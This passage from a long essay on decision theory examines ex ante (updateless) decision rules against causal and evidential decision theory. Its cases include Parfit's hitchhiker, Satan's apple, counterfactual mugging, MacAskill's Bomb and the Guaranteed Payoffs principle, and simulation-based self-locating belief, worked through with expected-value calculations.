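If the rule no longer requires an actual resolution, it applies to everyone, but it loses much of what made McClennen's view attractive. Someone who made a resolution on Friday can cite it as a reason on Monday, while someone who made none can only say that she would have made one. Similarly, a homeowner isn't entitled to an insurance payment just because she would have insured her house if she had known it was going to burn down.

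### Making oneself act irrationally

Parfit rejected Gauthier's argument, and returned to it in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) because his first attempt to refute it had not convinced Gauthier. He holds that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. If the traveller had a pill that would make him hand $1,000 to whoever drove him home, it would plainly be rational to swallow it in front of the driver. But giving her the money at his door would do him no more good than it would have done without the pill. On Parfit's view, paying is therefore still irrational, even though it was worth becoming a person who would pay.

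Broome, whom Greene also quotes, makes a similar objection to the claim that an intention is itself a reason to act. The practical argument for this claim is that our lives would go better if intentions were reasons, and therefore they are reasons. Even if our lives would go better, the conclusion needs a further premise, because many false claims would be good for us if they were true.

Gauthier can answer this because he thinks the standards of deliberation exist to serve an aim. If so, how well we do by following a standard is the right kind of evidence for it, even though benefiting from believing a claim about the weather is no evidence that the claim is true. Parfit and Broome would have to deny that standards of rationality get their authority from serving an aim. Greene sides with Gauthier here, because he thinks rationality is a kind of reliability.

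Schwarz makes a different objection. He thinks that an agent who binds herself to one-boxing turns her later self into an automaton, who carries out the plan without weighing her information and aims, and so decides nothing. A rational person may therefore end up one-boxing, but in his opinion nobody can rationally *decide* to one-box. Schwarz suggests how people come to think otherwise. They begin with the sensible idea of binding themselves before a prediction. They then extend it to binding themselves in advance for every Newcomb problem, including those they don't expect. Finally, they conclude that the agent needn't act blindly after all, and can deliberately choose whatever successful agents are disposed to do.

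This description fits the pill case better than it fits McClennen's resolute chooser. She knows that she could keep the money, remembers why she resolved not to, and pays. She clearly seems to have made a decision. Schwarz can still call that decision irrational, but comparing her to an automaton doesn't show that it is.

Meacham distinguishes two senses of "binding", which helps show where the two sides differ. It can mean having an extra option, such as swallowing the pill, that leads straight to the outcome of following a plan, or it can mean having the willpower to do later what one plans now. Only the first helps followers of CDT. Suppose a follower with perfect willpower plans to pay the driver. At her door CDT recommends keeping the money, so either she keeps it or she is no longer following CDT. Willpower can't help her while she holds that theory, so McClennen had to propose a different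 one.

### Satan's Apple

A defender of the standard theories may reply that the traveller's only problem is that he has no pill. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend this kind of reply in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), using a puzzle that involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. If she takes finitely many, she eats them and stays in the Garden, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her.

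In Meacham's version, the first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so the whole apple is worth 1. Expulsion is worth -10. Satan makes the second offer 30 seconds after the first, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he makes all the offers within a minute.

Eve thinks that taking one piece doesn't affect whether she will take any other. When Satan offers her the first piece, she reasons that if she is going to take infinitely many others, refusing this one won't save her. If she isn't, taking it does no harm. Either way she is 1/2 better off with the piece. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, nine units worse than if she had refused every piece.

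Comparing plans gives a different result. Taking the first *n* pieces and then stopping is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so stopping after ten gives her more than 0.999. No plan is best, because she could always do slightly better by taking one more piece, but many are excellent.

Arntzenius and colleagues explain why an ordinary plan won't save her. Suppose she decides to take a million pieces and no more. After a million pieces she is free to reconsider, and the next piece is still worth having, so she goes on. They accept that she is rationally required to bring about her own expulsion. To make this easier to accept, they replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides whether she takes one particular piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others and should say yes to piece 37. Together the advisers cause her expulsion, although none of them has made a mistake.

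They also describe a man, Fred, who has to say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. They think he should form an intention to keep saying "1" if he can. His case seems to differ from Eve's because he never has a reason to abandon his intention, whereas she has one at every piece. On their view, then, a plan can settle a choice between equally good acts, but it can't outweigh a reason to do something else.

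They conclude that people like Eve are "punished, not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They say explicitly that lacking this ability is not a deficiency in rationality, although Schwarz attributes to them the stronger view that an ideally rational agent would have it, and is somewhat sympathetic to that view. They also deny that a series of choices could be irrational if each choice in it is rational. People decide one thing at a time, they argue, and a standard that applied only to the whole series would give nobody a reason to do anything.

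### Meacham's reply

Meacham generalizes their position into the Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

The principle would excuse EDT for leaving its followers poor in the transparent problem and for the money they lose betting on the Red Sox, since binding would prevent both. It wouldn't fully excuse CDT, because binding can't help a causal theorist if the prediction was made before she was born.

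Meacham rejects the principle by comparing it with an older defence of CDT. In a story from Gibbard and Harper, a man knows that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death chose the city weeks ago by predicting, very reliably, where the man would be. If the man expects to go to Aleppo, he has reason to think that Death will be there, so CDT favours Damascus. But once he expects to go to Damascus, CDT favours Aleppo. Some causal theorists reply that he should toss a coin. If Death can't predict the coin, the man has an even chance of surviving and no reason to change his mind.

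Meacham objects that this reply changes the problem by giving the man a third option when he had only two. It also makes Death a worse predictor, since Death can now foresee the man's decisions but not how his coin will land. Being able to randomise would help the man, but so would knowing everything, and nobody would excuse a theory's bad advice just because it harms only people who aren't omniscient.

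Meacham thinks the same is true of binding. Someone who complains that CDT leads Eve to disaster is talking about Eve as she is, so replying that she would be fine if she could bind herself only describes a different situation. Greene makes the same point about charm. If Parfit could charm any driver into giving him a lift, he would get home whatever theory he followed, but we wouldn't conclude that a lack of charm is what leaves him stranded in the desert.

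Not every theory fails Eve, so the standard theories can't be defended on that ground. Meacham's cohesive rule allows her to stop after some finite number of pieces, because many plans of that kind come close enough to the highest value a plan could have. The rule only permits her to stop, as Meacham notes, while Gauthier's and McClennen's theories require her to if she planned to beforehand.

His reply succeeds against the excuse. If it is a bad result that Eve loses the Garden although other rules would have kept her there, it is still a bad result when she can't bind herself. But this doesn't show that she should refuse piece 37. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes agents in such puzzles as open to a money pump, even though their preferences have no obvious defect. A money pump is a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the agent poorer. One can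 agree that this is troubling without knowing which of Eve's choices to criticise. Greene suggests that, puzzles about infinity aside, only reliable predictions can make people do worse by choosing the best act each time. If he is right, an argument from Eve's case to Newcomb's problem also needs a reason to think the two have the same solution.

### Two questions or one

Perhaps both sides of this argument can be right, because they answer different questions. One question is which plan, or which kind of person, does best, and the answer is "pay". The other is which act does best for someone already at her door, and the answer is "keep the money".

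*Why one-box?*, a post on LessWrong, develops this idea in an imaginary dialogue. The two-boxer agrees that one-boxers end up richer, and that a rational person would adopt a one-boxing theory for all predictions not yet made. But he credits a decision only with the winnings it causes, and attributes the rest to the kind of person the agent already was. If one-boxers mean only that the kind of person matters more than the decision, he agrees with them.

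Several readers of the post rejected this settlement. One replied that two-boxers think someone who faced the boxes should actually take both, so they aren't just using the word "rational" differently. Another asked what a two-boxer would do if the opaque box held his daughter's life instead of a million dollars. The two-boxer can answer, as before, that she dies because of what he was like at the time of the prediction, which he can no longer control. That answer is consistent, but it also shows that the disagreement is about more than words.

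The traveller at his door has the same difficulty with the settlement. He must either pay or keep the money, so he can't do one as an answer to the first question and the other as an answer to the second. If rating plans doesn't affect what he should do now, ex ante rules aren't decision rules. If it does, they conflict with CDT and EDT.

Defenders of updateless rules can also argue that the settlement starts from the wrong description of a decision problem. It starts with a person who already has certain beliefs and options, and considers how to advise her. Someone designing an agent would start with a method of choosing and follow it through the whole story. In the hitchhiker case, the driver first works out what the method would do at the door, and if she gives the traveller a lift, the traveller later uses the method there. The method's answer to "what do I do at the door?" therefore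 determines both the prediction and whether the traveller pays. The method is scored by its average result, which is $899,100 if it pays and $100,000 if it refuses, and the act is not scored separately.

This test requires the agent's beliefs to match what happens in the story. The smoking lesion can fail this condition. A follower of CDT who knows that her theory will lead her to smoke has no reason to think that the statistics about ordinary smokers apply to her. The hitchhiker and the transparent problem meet the condition, because we can work out what the predictor does for any method we choose.

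A causal theorist will say, correctly, that the designer's score is just ex ante value. The updateless theorist therefore needs a further argument about what makes several decisions the decisions of one agent. The parts of an animal mostly work towards the same ends, and a person's decisions over time have a similar unity. Good advice to such a person shouldn't make some of her decisions work against others. The traveller in the desert and the traveller at the door want the same things. If she follows a theory on which the traveller at the door should keep the money, she is left in the desert, so the theory is bad advice for the person as a whole.

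This explains why keeping the money can feel like self-sabotage, but the argument depends on how far the two travellers still care about the same things. When he reaches his door, the rescue is over, and he may care only about what happens from then on. In counterfactual mugging, an agent may likewise care only about the world in which the coin landed heads, and not about the prize she would have won on tails. Someone with such concerns isn't working against herself when she refuses to pay. The argument has force only for people who, when they choose, care about how the whole plan turns out.

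### Keeping faith with a past self

On another proposal, keeping the money is the rational act, but one should pay anyway. On this view, decision theory is about which act is best, and carrying out the earlier plan is loyalty to one's past self. Anyone can commit today to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Few people would object to this commitment, since by definition it covers only things worth committing to. Someone who has made it then pays the driver much as an honest person keeps a promise that has become inconvenient.

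Something similar happens in ordinary life. Greene describes a runner who usually does four laps of the park but can't face them today. He can get himself out of the house by agreeing with himself to do only three. But he knows that after three laps, a fourth will probably seem best. If he expects to break the agreement, it loses its appeal and he gets no exercise. He is both the predictor and the person predicted, and he is better off if he can trust himself to stop at three.

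This proposal is attractive because it requires no strange claims about influencing the past or about worlds that don't exist. But it gives up the inference this section began with, because it agrees with Parfit that the act itself is irrational. It also brings back McClennen's difficulty, since loyalty requires an actual commitment and so doesn't cover predictions made before that commitment. A supporter can reply that hardly anyone has yet been the subject of a prediction detailed enough for this to matter, which is probably true of most of us but not of the agents in the thought experiments.

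Whether people could keep such a commitment when the stakes are high is a question for psychology. It is easy enough to imagine someone paying a driver $1,000, but much harder to imagine her sticking to her plan in Bomb, where doing so means burning to death.

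## The objection that such rules refuse sure gains

The main objection to ex ante rules is that they can require someone to turn down a benefit she could have for certain. The best-known example is Bomb, which MacAskill (2019) uses in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* to argue that functional decision theory violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain which state the world is in and what you would get from each act, you should choose the act that gets you the most.

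This principle is weaker than causal dominance because it applies only when one possible state remains. Followers of EDT and CDT both respect it because there are no probabilities to dispute, although they disagree about what to do when the box is opaque. MacAskill thinks it should constrain any plausible decision theory, since someone who already knows what each act would bring her doesn't need expected utility.

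A Bayesian may object that nobody should be completely certain of anything about the world. MacAskill replies that anything in your evidence already has credence 1, and that one could write a similar principle for people who are nearly certain. The objection does not help much anyway, because someone who is only 99.99 per cent sure that a box contains a live bomb still has an excellent reason to leave it alone.

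Ex ante rules rarely conflict with the principle, and can do so only when something reacts to your plan. MacAskill gives an everyday example of an apparent conflict. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. He argues that if you maximised expected utility by your earlier beliefs, you would order avocado. Abram Demski, who proposed the policy-selection method described earlier, replied in the comments that the best plan is to order whichever you turn out to like. Demski is right, because nothing in a sandwich shop reacts to your plan.

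### Leaving the thousand behind

The conflict is mildest in the transparent Newcomb problem. A woman who follows the best plan sees the million in one box and leaves behind the $1,000 in the other. She knows that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should take both. Still, she leaves with $1,000,000, and if she had been someone who takes both boxes, she would probably have found the first one empty.

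Her choice is harder to defend in the unconditional version, where one time in a hundred she finds the box empty and still leaves the $1,000. She gives up the same sum as before, but this time her plan hasn't won her the million.

Schwarz describes a case with higher stakes in *On Functional Decision Theory*. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He predicts very reliably who will pay, and you are certain you will never be in this position again. Under functional decision theory you should refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay, since you can no longer avoid the blackmail.

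The answer depends greatly on how reliable the blackmailer is. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that the probability of his approaching you is *p* if you would pay and 1 − *p* if you would refuse. A plan to pay costs *p* dollars on average, and a plan to refuse costs (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. Refusing is better only if he makes fewer than about one mistake in a million. At an accuracy of 0.99, you should pay him even under an ex ante rule.

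### Bomb

MacAskill's own case has an even better predictor. You have to take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to find out which you would choose, and put the bomb in Left if, and only if, she expected you to take Right. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. She wrote in a note to you that she expected you to take Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

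You have a happy life. You are the last person in the universe, so you have no reputation to protect, and nobody will ever predict your acts again. Followers of EDT and CDT pay the $100. According to MacAskill, followers of functional decision theory take Left and burn, which he considers far less plausible than the worst advice of EDT or CDT.

An ex ante rule could favour taking Left even after you read such a note. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for you as losing *D* dollars. If you plan to take Left regardless of the note, you lose *D* with a probability of one in 10²⁴, whereas if you plan to take Right, you almost always lose $100. Left is the better plan as long as *D* is less than 10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

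This calculation assumes that the simulated version of you also saw a bomb. MacAskill does not specify what it saw, as one of his commenters pointed out. If it saw an empty Left box, it took Left, as anyone would, and the bomb is there only because the predictor made her one mistake in a trillion trillion. In that case, what you would do on seeing a bomb had no influence on her prediction, so the best plan is to take Right if you see one. Similarly, in the conditional version of the transparent problem, you lose nothing by planning to take the thousand when the other box is empty.

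In the comments on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), readers worked out a further difficulty with the note. Someone might plan to do the opposite of the prediction in it. If the predictor always left a truthful note, she would be wrong about this person every time. She can therefore have the stated failure rate only if such people never play or if truthful notes are extremely rare. One reader calculated that the best plan for a version with very rare notes is to take Left if there is no note and Right if there is one.

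MacAskill's objection needs the reading on which the predictor simulated you looking at the bomb and the note. That reading is coherent, but even then an ex ante rule favours taking Left only if you trust the story almost completely. Let *δ* be the probability, at the evaluation point, that the bomb and the note would be there whatever you planned to do, perhaps because somebody faked them. Planning to take Left saves you $100 if the story is true but kills you if it isn't, so it is the worse plan when *δ* is above 100/*D*, where *D* is the dollar value you place on your life. If *D* is $10 million, the threshold is one in 100,000. Hardly anyone who found such a note could be sure enough to meet it, so an ex ante rule would almost never lead a real person to die this way. The objection is about what someone should do if they could be that sure.

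### Paying for a coin that has already landed

Much less money is at stake in counterfactual mugging, but the case is harder to explain away. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced the case, which Dai later used. In Nesov's version, a perfectly honest predictor called Omega tosses a coin, it lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. Before the toss, a plan to pay was worth $4,950 on average, and a plan to refuse was worth nothing.

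Nesov rules out the obvious ways around the problem. You hear of the game only after the toss, so you couldn't have signed a contract beforehand to forfeit $1,000 if you refused Omega. You will also never see Omega again. Some readers may believe that every possible outcome happens in some branch of a quantum universe, so Nesov adds that the coin lands tails in nearly all branches, which leaves hardly any version of you who collects the $10,000.

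One reader compared this with a neighbour who buys a $100 lottery ticket on your behalf while you are out. The ticket has an even chance of winning $10,000, but it loses, and he asks for his money back. Two other readers would repay him. But unlike Omega, the neighbour has spent $100 for your benefit and will still be living next door afterwards.

In Barnett's version, the Curious Benefactor, the player is offered the game by a rich psychologist, and the stakes are $5 and $1,000,000, so the plan to pay has an expected value of $499,997.50. Barnett worries that a fraud could exploit people who pay by tossing a coin in private until it lands tails and only then describing the game. He replies that this would be a different decision problem, in which his rule would not recommend paying.

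That is correct if the agent knows which of the two games she is in. Suppose instead that at her evaluation point she has credence *s* that the psychologist is honest, and otherwise expects him to ask for $5 with no chance of a prize. Paying is the better plan if 499,997.50 × *s* is greater than 5 × (1 − *s*), which is true once *s* exceeds about one in 100,000. A fraud who promises a large enough prize can therefore collect from people who are almost sure he is a fraud. Omega's smaller prize gives better protection, because *s* would have to exceed about 2 per cent.

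The table compares these cases, assuming that the predictor's accuracy is 0.99 for the transparent boxes and that the simulated agent in Bomb saw the bomb.

| Case | What the agent gives up | What she has gained from her plan | How often someone with this plan faces the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full box visible | $1,000 | Very probably the million | 99 times in 100 |
| Empty box, unconditional version | $1,000 | Nothing | Once in 100 |
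| Bomb | Her life, to avoid paying $100 | Nothing | Once in 10²⁴ |
| Counterfactual mugging | $100 | Nothing | Every other time |
| Curious Benefactor | $5 | Nothing | Every other time |

### When a plan gives up a small gain

The coin cases belong to a wider class. Suppose that someone may offer the agent a small gain *g*, and that the probability of this offer, *r*, is the same whatever she plans to do about it. Suppose also that, at her evaluation point, she gives a probability of *q* to a world in which a predictor pays *G* to people he expects to refuse the gain. He is right with probability *p*. Then:

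V(refuse) = qpG

V(take) = q(1 − p)G + rg

Refusing is the better plan when the first is greater than the second:

q(2p − 1)G > rg

In counterfactual mugging, *q* and *r* are both 1/2, and the small gain is the $100 she could keep. Paying is then the better plan if Omega is right more than 50.5 per cent of the time. In the Curious Benefactor, the required accuracy is only 50.00025 per cent. In Bomb and the transparent Newcomb problem, her plan also affects how likely she is to face the choice, so *r* isn't fixed and those cases must be calculated separately.

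Under such a rule, even a very small chance of a predictor can require an agent to refuse a sure gain. Suppose there is an even chance that someone will offer her $1, so *r* is 0.5. She also thinks there is one chance in 100,000 (*q* = 0.00001) that a predictor with an accuracy of 0.9 pays $1,000,000 to people who would turn the dollar down. A plan to refuse gains her 0.00001 × (0.9 − 0.1) × $1,000,000, or $8, on average, and costs her $0.50. She should therefore refuse the dollar, even if she has learned for certain by the time of the offer that her world contains no such predictor. She could set *q* to zero only if she evaluated the plan from a point after that discovery.

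### Predictors who pay the other sort of person

Perhaps there are also predictors who reward people for taking the dollar, like the collector of human types discussed earlier. If *q\** is the probability of a predictor who pays *G* to takers and is equally accurate, the condition becomes:

(q − q\*)(2p − 1)G > rg

If *q* and *q\** are equal, the left side is zero and the agent should take the dollar. A reader of Nesov's post made this objection using a character called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone he predicts would have refused to pay Omega. The reader imagined a magic box from which either No-mega or Omega will emerge. Another reader, using a prize only ten times as large as the payment, calculated that planning to pay is better if the chance of No-mega is below 9/29. With Nesov's figures, the limit is 99/299, about 33 per cent. The limit is below one half because No-mega always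 pays people who would refuse, while Omega pays the others only after heads.

Several readers answered that No-mega is irrelevant because Omega is the one who turned up. This answer is awkward for an ex ante rule. If the agent may use Omega's arrival to dismiss No-mega, it is hard to see why she may not also use the fact that the coin landed tails to dismiss heads. One reader raised this dilemma, and a defender replied that an updateless agent can still respond to her circumstances, and that meeting Omega is much more probable than meeting Omega while No-mega secretly watches. The objector accepted that the answer depends on these probabilities, but the agent must now have a view, before meeting anyone, about how common each kind of predictor is.

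A small difference in probability can also upset the cancellation. In the example with the dollar, *q\** has to be at least 93.75 per cent of *q* before she should take it. If the prize is $1 billion instead of $1 million, *q\** has to be more than 99.99 per cent of *q*. An agent with no information about predictors might think the two kinds equally probable, but the slightest reason to expect one kind more than the other, such as a suspicion that powerful beings reward generosity, would determine what she does with every small gain that such predictors might care about. So it is only by luck that opposite predictors can make an ex ante rule agree with Guaranteed Payoffs again.

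### Judging the bet or judging the act

Defenders often point out how rare some of these situations are. Demski compares someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. Almost all people who would take Left find no bomb there and save $100.

But the person reading the note can still take Right, whereas a gambler who has lost can't take back her stake. The plan was a good bet, which explains why someone would have wanted to be committed to it beforehand, but that person hasn't been committed to anything. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) therefore argues that the rarity of the situation is irrelevant to someone who already knows where the bomb is.

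The same essay gives a case in which the rule can't be defended by saying such losses are rare. A predictor puts everyone in the world to sleep. He wakes you only if he predicts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit, and he is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If being awake is worth *W* and keeping the leg is worth *L*, planning to cut it off is worth 0.999 × (*W* − *L*), and planning to keep it is worth 0.001 × *W*. Cutting it off is the better plan unless keeping the leg is worth at least about 99.9 per cent as much as being awake. Of the people who plan to cut it off, 999 in every thousand wake up and have to do it.

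Demski's other argument, which doesn't depend on rarity, judges a rule as someone designing an agent would, by its average result over the whole story. He thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should specify some process that puts people into it. The description of Bomb gives a failure rate, so it already includes the many people who never find a bomb. Demski compares this to a one-player game in which the best strategy need not be the best continuation from every point. He accepts that someone who knows only that Left would kill her and that Right costs $100 has a different problem, even though each act would have the same result as in Bomb.

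Demski's criterion gives a clear meaning to the claim that ex ante rules do best, and it sets a point from which to evaluate them without going back to a state of no evidence. But it also makes the right act depend on how the scenario began, even after the agent has learned everything that matters to its outcome. MacAskill would regard that as the mistake, and appealing to the criterion can't show otherwise, because he and Demski disagree about whether to average over the whole process.

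MacAskill admits that philosophers assess characters, motives and sets of rules as well as acts. An indirect theory assesses acts by whether they fit the best rules. His example is Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, on which the right act need not have the best results. A defender of ex ante rules can say that Guaranteed Payoffs assumes a direct theory of acts. MacAskill replies that functional decision theory would then not be a rival to CDT, which is a direct theory of acts.

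MacAskill also questions whether the best character is the one that an ex ante rule would give you. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows their theory, functional decision theory (FDT). MacAskill replies that this depends on what the parent knows. If the predictors are long dead and the father doesn't know what is in his daughter's boxes, he would hope that she follows EDT or FDT. If he does know and she doesn't, he would hope that she follows CDT. The appeal to a loving parent therefore doesn't settle which point to evaluate from, because the same question arises for the father.

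### Keeping assurances

Guaranteed Payoffs also has the unwelcome consequence that Parfit's hitchhiker should keep his money once he is home, so he never gets the lift. Barnett defends paying the Curious Benefactor as well by appealing to such cases, where it helps to give assurances that others believe.

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Jan Betley asks whether the hitchhiker has to break the principle. If he successfully commits himself in the desert, he has no decision left to make in the city, and the principle applies only to decisions. Carlsmith answers that this works if committing oneself literally removes the choice, but that we usually think a person still chooses whether to keep a promise. An ex ante rule is also supposed to apply to people who never committed themselves, and they still have a choice.

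The defence from assurances covers fewer cases than Barnett wants. The hitchhiker pays for a rescue he has already received, and the woman who leaves $1,000 beside the million very probably has the million because of her plan. But nobody has done anything for the person who pays after tails or the person who reads the note in Bomb. Gauthier's limit on acting from intentions that leave you worse off separates the two groups. It permits paying the driver but forbids paying Omega after tails, and it certainly forbids taking Left. So someone can believe in keeping assurances, reject Guaranteed Payoffs for that reason, and still think an ex ante rule goes too far.

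### Doubting that the bomb is real

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* gives a different defence of taking Left. The predictor ran a simulation, and the simulated person saw what you see, so you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulated one. If you are the simulated one, taking Left burns nobody and ensures that the real Left box is empty. On this view, you were never certain of your situation, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply.

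A commenter tested this with a version of the story in which the predictor works out what you would do by analysing your brain, without running a simulation. You then have no reason to think that you might be a simulated person, but the ex ante calculation is the same and Left is still the better plan. Another commenter confirmed that functional decision theory doesn't rely on doubts about whether you are simulated. Such doubts may give some people a reason to take Left in MacAskill's original story, but they don't explain why the rule selects Left.

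The doubts may not even favour Left. A reader of MacAskill's essay considered someone who cares only about what happens to herself. If she is simulated, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so neither box matters to her. If she is real, Left will kill her. She should therefore take Right.

### Sure gains and causal decision theory

Followers of CDT can also miss a sure gain. Spencer builds an argument on this in *An argument against causal decision theory*. A decision "guarantees" a sum if the agent knows that a particular option would pay it, and "forces" a sum if she knows that every option would. Spencer's argument uses the Guaranteed Principle, that a rational agent always prefers a decision that guarantees some sum to one that forces a smaller sum. His reason for the principle is that a rational agent never wants fewer options.

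He applies this to a game called the Frustrater. You may take an envelope containing $40, or one of two opaque boxes, A and B. A reliable predictor has put $100 in A if he expected you to take B, $100 in B if he expected you to take A, and $50 in each box if he expected you to take the envelope. The boxes always contain $100 between them, so their values under CDT add up to $100. At least one box must therefore be worth $50 or more, so a follower of CDT never takes the envelope.

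Now suppose she can enter either a room where she gets $35 or one where she has to play the Frustrater's game. She knows that in the second room she would choose a box and almost certainly find it empty, so she takes the $35. But the second room also has an envelope containing $40, which she could have taken. Spencer doesn't blame her for avoiding that room, given how she would behave in it. He argues that her mistake is being someone who has to protect herself from her own choices.

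An ex ante rule does better here. If the Frustrater's predictions are 90% accurate, a plan to take either box pays at most $10 on average, so the best plan is to enter the second room and take the envelope, unless she has a coin whose toss the Frustrater can't predict.

But ex ante rules can break Spencer's principle too, as a case constructed by adding an offer to the unconditional transparent problem shows. The agent finds an empty box beside the $1,000. Before she chooses, a stranger offers her $500 to walk away, and the predictor did not consider how she would answer him. The best plan is to accept, because otherwise she would take the empty box and get nothing. To protect herself from her own plan, she therefore prefers a decision that forces her to take $500 to one in which she could guarantee herself $1,000. Spencer's criticism of CDT seems to apply to her as well. He notes that one-boxers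 who object to causal dominance may object to his principle on similar grounds, and a defender of ex ante rules will have to reject the principle too.

Spencer does not think it is always irrational to end up without a sure gain. In a case he adapts from Ahmed, you first choose between an opaque box and the same box plus $10. The opaque box holds $50 if a predictor expected you to take it alone, and a debt of $50 if he expected you to take both. You must then bet on whether the predictor was right. You can stake $75 to win $25 if he was right, or $25 to win $75 if he was wrong.

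| What you do | Box holds $50 | Box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that he was right | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, bet that he was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that he was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet that he was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

A follower of CDT who thinks the two possible contents are equally likely takes both boxes and then bets that the predictor was right. She is certain to lose $15, although she could have guaranteed herself $25. Spencer thinks that each of her choices may still be rational, because she makes them at different times and with different evidence. If the predictor is 90% accurate, the best plan is to take one box and bet that the predictor was right, which is worth $55.

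Causal theorists can therefore hardly call a rule absurd just because its followers sometimes miss a sure gain. They have to say why missing it in a single act is worse. MacAskill's answer is that in a single act the agent knows exactly what she is giving up and gives it up anyway, which a follower of CDT never does. This difference is why Bomb seems so much worse than the loss of $15.

### Accepting the verdict

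Some defenders accept that one should refuse the gain. Barnett says the biggest problem for his rule is that it counts a world the agent knows she isn't in, but he would still "bite the bullet" and pay the $5 in the Curious Benefactor. Carlsmith doesn't think the objection is decisive, even when the agent is certain that she is choosing the lower payoff. He is more troubled by the choice of evaluation point.

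Schwarz, who would pay the blackmailer his dollar, concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Guaranteed Payoffs is no more neutral than the verdicts it supports, since anyone who would leave $1,000 beside a visible million has already rejected it. The cases can still influence people who are undecided. Someone may find the argument for one-boxing attractive, discover that it also implies taking the box with the bomb, and decide that she is more confident that she should avoid burning to death than she is of any step in the argument.

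Ex ante value gives her no reason to pay the Curious Benefactor his $5 but take Right in Bomb. Planning to pay the $5 costs $2.50 on average for an average prize of $500,000, a return of 200,000 to one. If she values her life at $10 million, planning to take Left costs a hundred-thousandth of a trillionth of a dollar on average and saves $100. That return is far higher, so by the rule's own measure Bomb is much the easier decision.

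## Reaching the same plan by doubting where one is

An ex ante rule tells the agent to set aside some of what she knows when she ranks her plans. A follower of CDT might make the same choices because she doubts that she knows those things. Suppose the predictor makes his forecast by running a detailed simulation of her. She then can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one, as in the simulation defence of taking Left in Bomb.

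Cooper and colleagues credit this idea to several writers, including Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Radford Neal in 2006. If the agent is the simulated person, her choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty, so one-boxing is $1,000,000 better. If she is the real person, the predictor has already acted, and one-boxing is $1,000 worse. With equal credence in each possibility, the advantage of one-boxing under CDT is

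0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

Less doubt than that is enough, because one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever her credence that she is simulated exceeds one in 1,001.

In this reasoning, the agent's choice affects either only the prediction or only what she takes, and she doesn't know which. Functional decision theory and Spohn's causal argument instead treat one choice as bearing on both.

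### How likely is it that she is simulated?

The answer is less obvious when the predictor makes mistakes. The coin-tossing predictor described earlier is right 75 per cent of the time and simulates the agent only after tails. A plan to one-box was worth $750,000 against him, and a plan to two-box $251,000. Only the agent chooses after heads, but both the agent and the simulated copy choose after tails.

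The agent now needs a self-locating belief, a belief about which of several possible people or moments is her own. Philosophers argue about such beliefs using the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether the experimenters wake a woman once or twice, and a drug makes her forget any earlier waking. When she wakes, some say that her credence in heads should still be 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake at least once. Others say that it should be 1/3, because only a third of such wakings, on average, follow heads. These views are called halving and thirding. They give the agent in front of the boxes different credences:

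| | Heads, real | Tails, real | Tails, simulated | Advantage of one-boxing under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | $249,250 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | about $332,667 |

She one-boxes on either view, but only because the visible prize is so small. If the transparent box held $400,000, a plan to one-box would still be worth $750,000, against $650,000 for a plan to two-box. One-boxing would then be about $66,667 better under thirding, which matches the ranking of the plans, but $50,000 worse under halving.

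Thirding matches the plan because it weights each possible chooser by how often she occurs. There are 1.5 choosers per game on average, and $332,667 times 1.5 is $499,000, the difference in value between the two plans.

A causal reasoner also has a reason to prefer thirding that doesn't involve predictors. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a bet for someone in a situation like Sleeping Beauty's. On each waking she may accept a bet that pays her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs her $1 if it landed tails. A halver who follows CDT accepts every time, so she gains $1.10 after heads and loses $2 after tails, an average loss of 45 cents. She could avoid the loss by treating her acceptance now as evidence that she accepts on the other waking too, but followers of CDT don't reason that way. Tewolde, Oesterheld and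 colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, accordingly describe an approach that pairs a form of halving with EDT, while Cooper and colleagues pair thirding with CDT.

### The absent-minded driver

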